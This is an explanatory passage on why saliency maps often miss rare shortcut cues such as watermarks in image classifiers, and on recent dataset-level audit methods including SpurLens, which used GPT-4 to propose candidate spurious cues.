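A map can highlight a cue only if the cue is in the photograph. Suppose 2% of the pictures in a class have a watermark that the network uses. Someone who looks at ten random maps from that class has only about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of seeing at least one watermarked picture. If they already suspect the watermark, they can choose ten pictures that contain it and compute the maps for the class it is linked to, as Adebayo and colleagues recommend in their 2022 study.

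The viewer also has to recognise the cue, and a map shows only where it is. The blur in the 2022 study affected only the background, so even a perfect map would have shown that the background mattered but not that blur was the reason. Blur across a whole photograph would have no separate location for a map to show. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals that heatmaps can't show, such as a person's gender or race.

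If a saliency map highlights a tag in an image, the suspicion that the network uses the tag as a shortcut still needs an independent test, because maps of normal networks can highlight a tag too. Adding the tag to other images and counting how many of the network's answers change tests the suspicion directly. The map is most useful before that test, for choosing which cue to try.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is less pessimistic. It argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a measure for comparing kinds of explanation. But software can measure differences between two sets of maps that may be too subtle for a person to notice or interpret.

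### Audits since 2025

Researchers have recently tried to rely less on one person inspecting one map at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) argues that a practical audit should work without anyone marking shortcuts in advance, provide evidence about the whole dataset and produce statistics that people can interpret. These requirements address the problem of rare cues, although someone still has to decide whether a cue is legitimate. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) instead uses sensitive attributes that the auditor already knows and studies where the related shortcuts appear in the image.

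*SpurLens* (2025) used GPT-4 to list 32 possible cues for each of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, then tested their effect on several models that process both images and text. For "tench", a freshwater fish, the most influential cues included fishing rods and reeds. The tested models were not convolutional classifiers, but researchers could test the same cues in a ResNet-50. A language model is less likely to list cues with no obvious link to the class, such as the watermark that Anders and colleagues found on pictures of cartons by clustering saliency maps.
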